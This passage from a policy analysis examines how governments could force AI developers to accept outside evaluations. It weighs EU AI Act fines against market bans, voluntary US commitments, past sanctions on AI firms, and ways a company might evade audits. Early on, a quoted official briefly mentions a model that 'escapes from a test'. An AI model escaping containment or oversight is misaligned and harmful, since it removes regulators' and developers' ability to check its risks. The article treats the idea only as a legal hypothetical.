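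It has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and has not announced any restriction on a model or any compulsory evaluation. Both companies have answered its questions, so nobody knows how it would treat an outright refusal.

A company might also argue that the law does not cover its model. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers say it does not reach models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official told journalists the rules do apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. This reading would exclude a powerful model that a company keeps contained and uses only internally. The Commission could reply that Article 55 obliges companies to assess the risks of developing their most powerful models as well as selling them. The courts will probably have to settle this.

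### A fine of $1.2 billion, or the loss of Europe

For a company with a turnover of $40 billion last year, the largest possible fine would be 3 per cent of that, or $1.2 billion, which is about 11 days of sales.

Losing the European market would probably cost the company far more than the maximum fine. Developers rarely publish their European sales, so the shares used here are invented. If the EU accounted for 20 per cent of turnover, a ban would remove $8 billion of sales a year. If the company saved half of that in computing and other costs, it would be $4 billion a year worse off, more than three times the maximum fine. At the same rate of savings, the fine would exceed the first year's loss only if the EU accounted for less than 6 per cent of sales.

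Now suppose the company expects an evaluation to cost it $2 billion, because a release might be delayed or its methods might leak. It would rather pay the fine than let the evaluators in. But if it also sees a probability b that the Commission will ban its models for a year, it should let them in when

1.2 + 4b > 2

which means when b is above 20 per cent. The fine alone is too small in this example, but even a modest chance of a ban is enough.

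Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover. If this company doubles its sales to $80 billion, the maximum fine of $1.2 billion is only 1.5 per cent of that.

The Commission may hesitate to impose a ban, since European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it too. It may also be slow. It opened inquiries into Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, in March 2024, and fined the company €890 million in July 2026. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that Google changed its search results that September so that they no longer favoured its own services. The pressure seems to have worked, but it took more than two years, and an AI company may replace its model within months, before anyone has inspected it.

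### American audits and promises

The US state of Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of large AI developers, and it can sue a company that refuses one. But Illinois doesn't control exports or the national market, and Congress could override its law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the federal government may side with a company that objects to an audit.

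The national commitments are voluntary. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

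A company that openly declines to sign such a promise, or later drops it, therefore faces no set penalty. It might lose customers or face a stricter law later. If it claimed to have passed an audit it had refused, regulators could accuse it of deceiving the public.

Europe's code of practice for AI developers is voluntary too, and Meta refused to sign it. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but must show in some other way that it does. It also has no commitments under the code that the Commission would have to take into account when setting a fine.

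### Sanctions on AI companies so far

Governments have already used several harsher measures on companies that develop AI, mostly for reasons unrelated to audits.

| Measure | Target | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List, 2019 | SenseTime and other Chinese AI firms | Surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang | They kept operating, mainly in China |
| US ban on buying shares, 2021 | SenseTime | The same surveillance | It delayed its Hong Kong listing by weeks, then raised about $740 million |
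| Halt to trading on Nasdaq, 2022 | Yandex, a Russian search and AI company | The invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed | Trading resumed in 2024, after its Dutch parent had sold the Russian business |
| EU asset freeze, 2022 | Arkady Volozh, Yandex's founder | Search results that promoted the Kremlin's view of the war | He resigned and later condemned the war, and the EU lifted the freeze in 2024 |
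| Italian ban, 2023 | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Breaches of privacy law | OpenAI made changes and returned within a month |
| US Entity List, 2025 | Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer | Helping to modernise China's armed forces | It kept releasing models and listed in Hong Kong in 2026 |
| Italian ban, 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer | Inadequate answers to the privacy regulator | Its app left Italian app stores, but its models stayed available for download |

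The DeepSeek ban is the only one of these that punished a company for failing to answer an inspector's questions. DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. OpenAI faced a ban from the same regulator two years earlier and complied within weeks. OpenAI was building a business in Europe, while DeepSeek depended much less on European customers. Two cases prove little, but they fit the earlier evidence on market access.

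The US Entity List made American chips harder for SenseTime and Zhipu to get, but it did not stop either company. Accepting an audit would not have gotten them off the list, because the United States had listed them for the customers they served. A ban from American exchanges would also have little effect on them, because both raised money in Hong Kong.

Volozh's case is more encouraging, since he did what the EU wanted and got sanctions relief. But he was a founder with a large stake and a public role. The owners of a big AI developer may include pension funds and foreign governments, and freezing their assets over a refused audit would punish many people who had no say in the decision.

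No government is known to have cut an AI developer off from cloud computing or payment systems for refusing an audit. Losing cloud service would disrupt a developer immediately. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that the EU had just sanctioned, and Nayara lost access to its email and documents. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A similar suspension could take an AI developer's product offline if the developer rents all its computers. But the largest developers use several suppliers or own data centres, and the EU has little power to stop an American cloud company from serving an American customer in the United States.

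### Moving, publishing and using middlemen

A company can move to a country with looser rules, and it would have many to choose from. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Chinese and British researchers, examined 24 countries and found most of them weaker on verification and accountability than on setting up institutions.

A company cannot escape the AI Act by moving, however, because its duties depend on where it sells. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. To avoid the Act, the company would have to give up its European customers, which would have the same effect as a ban. A fine may still be hard to collect. Several European privacy regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, and it has largely ignored the fines.

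The country a company leaves may also continue to restrict it. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Chinese government opened a review and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal.

Publishing a model's weights is a stronger way to avoid an audit, because no regulator can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The legal duty would remain, since the AI Act's exemptions for open models don't cover those that pose the gravest risks. Evaluators could test the published model without asking the company, but they would need its help to examine its training data, security and unreleased models. The company could also no longer charge for exclusive use of the model, so avoiding the audit this way would be expensive for a developer with $40 billion of sales.

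A developer might also let another firm serve its European users. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer clearly excludes the EU and another firm builds the model into a product for sale there, that firm takes on the developer's duties. It could hardly meet them without the developer's documents, so law-abiding firms would probably stay away.

A European ban on an AI company that rejects audits might not stop people who are willing to break the law from using its models. In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell to China, said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get more than 16 million answers from its models. If that many requests got past a company that was trying to block them, a company that wanted European users could let in many more. Large businesses would be more cautious about breaking the ban because they need contracts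 and technical support, so it would still take away much of the company's revenue.

### When the home government steps in

Anthropic's Mythos model shows how a government can block access that a company is willing to give. In late May 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the model, which is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed the American government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. In June Washington restricted foreign access under its export controls, and ENISA was left out, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore the model to some American organisations later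 that month.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic offered access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes part of the delay to haggling over the scope of the access and part to the White House. The access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic broke no European rule, since the Commission was asking for voluntary cooperation.

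If the Commission made a formal demand under Article 92, the company could be fined 3 per cent of turnover for obeying the same American order, or prosecuted at home for defying it. Most companies would obey the government that can imprison their managers. A larger fine would not change that, because the company no longer controls the decision. The Commission would have to negotiate with the United States, as American audit regulators had to negotiate with the Chinese government.

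Chinese developers face a similar conflict. China's 2021 data security law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval. A Chinese company that wanted to satisfy the AI Office might therefore need the Chinese government's consent.

A government can also threaten the regulator while leaving the company free to comply. In December 2025 the Trump administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the bloc's digital rules, from entering the United States. It also threatened to restrict European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral as one of them. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business.

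The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. A retaliatory US tariff of one extra percentage point would come to over €5 billion a year, more than four times the largest fine on the company in the earlier example. European carmakers would then have a reason to lobby against an AI audit. A developer that expects this pressure to make the Commission back down before imposing a ban may refuse evaluators it would otherwise have admitted.
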